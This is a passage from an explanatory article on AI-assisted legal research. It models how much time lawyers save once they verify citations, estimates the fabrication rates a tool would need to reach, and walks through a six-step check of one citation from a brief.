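Some of the time that AI appears to save comes from not reading the cases, and checking takes that part away. The rest can survive. Let S be the hours spent searching, D the hours drafting and R the hours reading the cases that the brief cites. A careful lawyer without AI spends S + D + R. With AI, the lawyer spends G hours prompting and editing, F hours chasing false leads and looking for cases the tool missed, and the same R hours reading. The saving is

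(S + D + R) − (G + F + R) = S + D − G − F

A careful lawyer does the reading with or without the tool, so reading time doesn't affect the time saved. If searching and drafting used to take ten hours, and G is three hours and F is two, the lawyer saves five hours.

F is the main problem, because finding a controlling case the draft omits can mean redoing the research. If the lawyer repeats all of it, F is at least as large as S, and any saving must come from drafting.

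Liu and colleagues cite Chang's argument that cheaper drafting will lead to more filings. Courts may then lose time even if lawyers save it, because the people who read briefs would have more to check.

### Will better models end the need?

Elrod wrote in February that the hallucination problem "has no end in sight". That may be too pessimistic about invented cases, since models have improved and the best ones can search. But to keep fabricated citations out of 99% of briefs with 20 citations, a tool could fabricate only about one citation in 2,000, if errors are independent. The best rate in the Princeton experiment, 1.23%, was about 25 times higher. To show with 95% confidence that a tool meets this standard, a tester would need to check roughly 6,000 citations without finding an error, because a test that finds no errors in n citations shows only that the true rate is probably below about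 3/n.

Even if fabrication ended, misread holdings would remain, which Elrod describes as a common form of the problem now. Citations could also still go out of date. *Riley* was decided eight days after Spears's trial, so a citation to *Finley* could have been correct when a lawyer wrote it and wrong by the time the judge ruled.

The appellate rulings of 2026 make no exception for good tools, but there is a good argument for one. Lawyers already rely on citators without reading every later opinion themselves, even though citators make mistakes. Software can also recheck a brief every day until the hearing, which no lawyer will do. If independent tests showed that a tool described holdings more reliably than a careful lawyer, courts could reasonably accept less reading, and Formal Opinion 512 already ties the amount of checking to testing. However, nobody has published such tests for the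 products now on sale.

### Checking one citation

One citation in *Whiting* can show what each step of a check does. The brief cited *Jones v. Hamilton County*, 29 F.4th 647, 655 (6th Cir. 2022), for how appeals courts review a certain kind of sanction. It also cited *Jones* as holding that self-represented people are exempt from that sanction.

1. **Find it.** Look up the number, then compare the name, court and year. Page 647 belongs to one Tenth Circuit decision and page 655 to another, and neither is about sanctions. A search by name finds a real *Jones v. Hamilton County*, an unpublished Sixth Circuit decision from 2023. This step catches invented cases and mismatched names, but misses anything wrong with how the brief uses a real case.
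2. **Read the cited page.** Search the opinion for any quoted words and read the text around them. This catches wrong pincites and made-up quotations. It can miss a genuine quotation that comes from a losing argument, a dissent or the lower court's ruling.
3. **Confirm the holding.** Read who won, on what facts and why. The real *Jones* does state the standard of review, but it upheld sanctions under the statute and did not create the exemption. This step catches reversed and stretched holdings, as well as dicta presented as law. It doesn't show whether the ruling controls in another court.
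4. **Confirm the court's binding force.** Check which court decided the case, whether the opinion is published, and whether the question is one of state or federal law. *Jones* is unpublished, so it is only persuasive. This catches authority from the wrong court or with overstated force, but misses later changes in the law.
5. **Run a citator.** This catches most express reversals and overrulings. It can miss a decision that undermines the case without naming it, or a case in good standing that repeats a dead rule, as *Reynolds* did with the standard from *Casey*. Someone without a paid citator can read the newest opinions that cite the case, which is slower and easier to get wrong.
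6. **Read the negative treatment.** Open the later opinions behind any warning and find out which point they affect. This catches mislabeled treatment and false alarms, such as a red symbol on *Chevron* for a lawyer who needs only its holding on the Clean Air Act. It can't catch a later decision that the citator never listed.

None of these steps will find a controlling case that the brief doesn't mention. To find one, someone has to research the legal question again without relying on the brief's citations.
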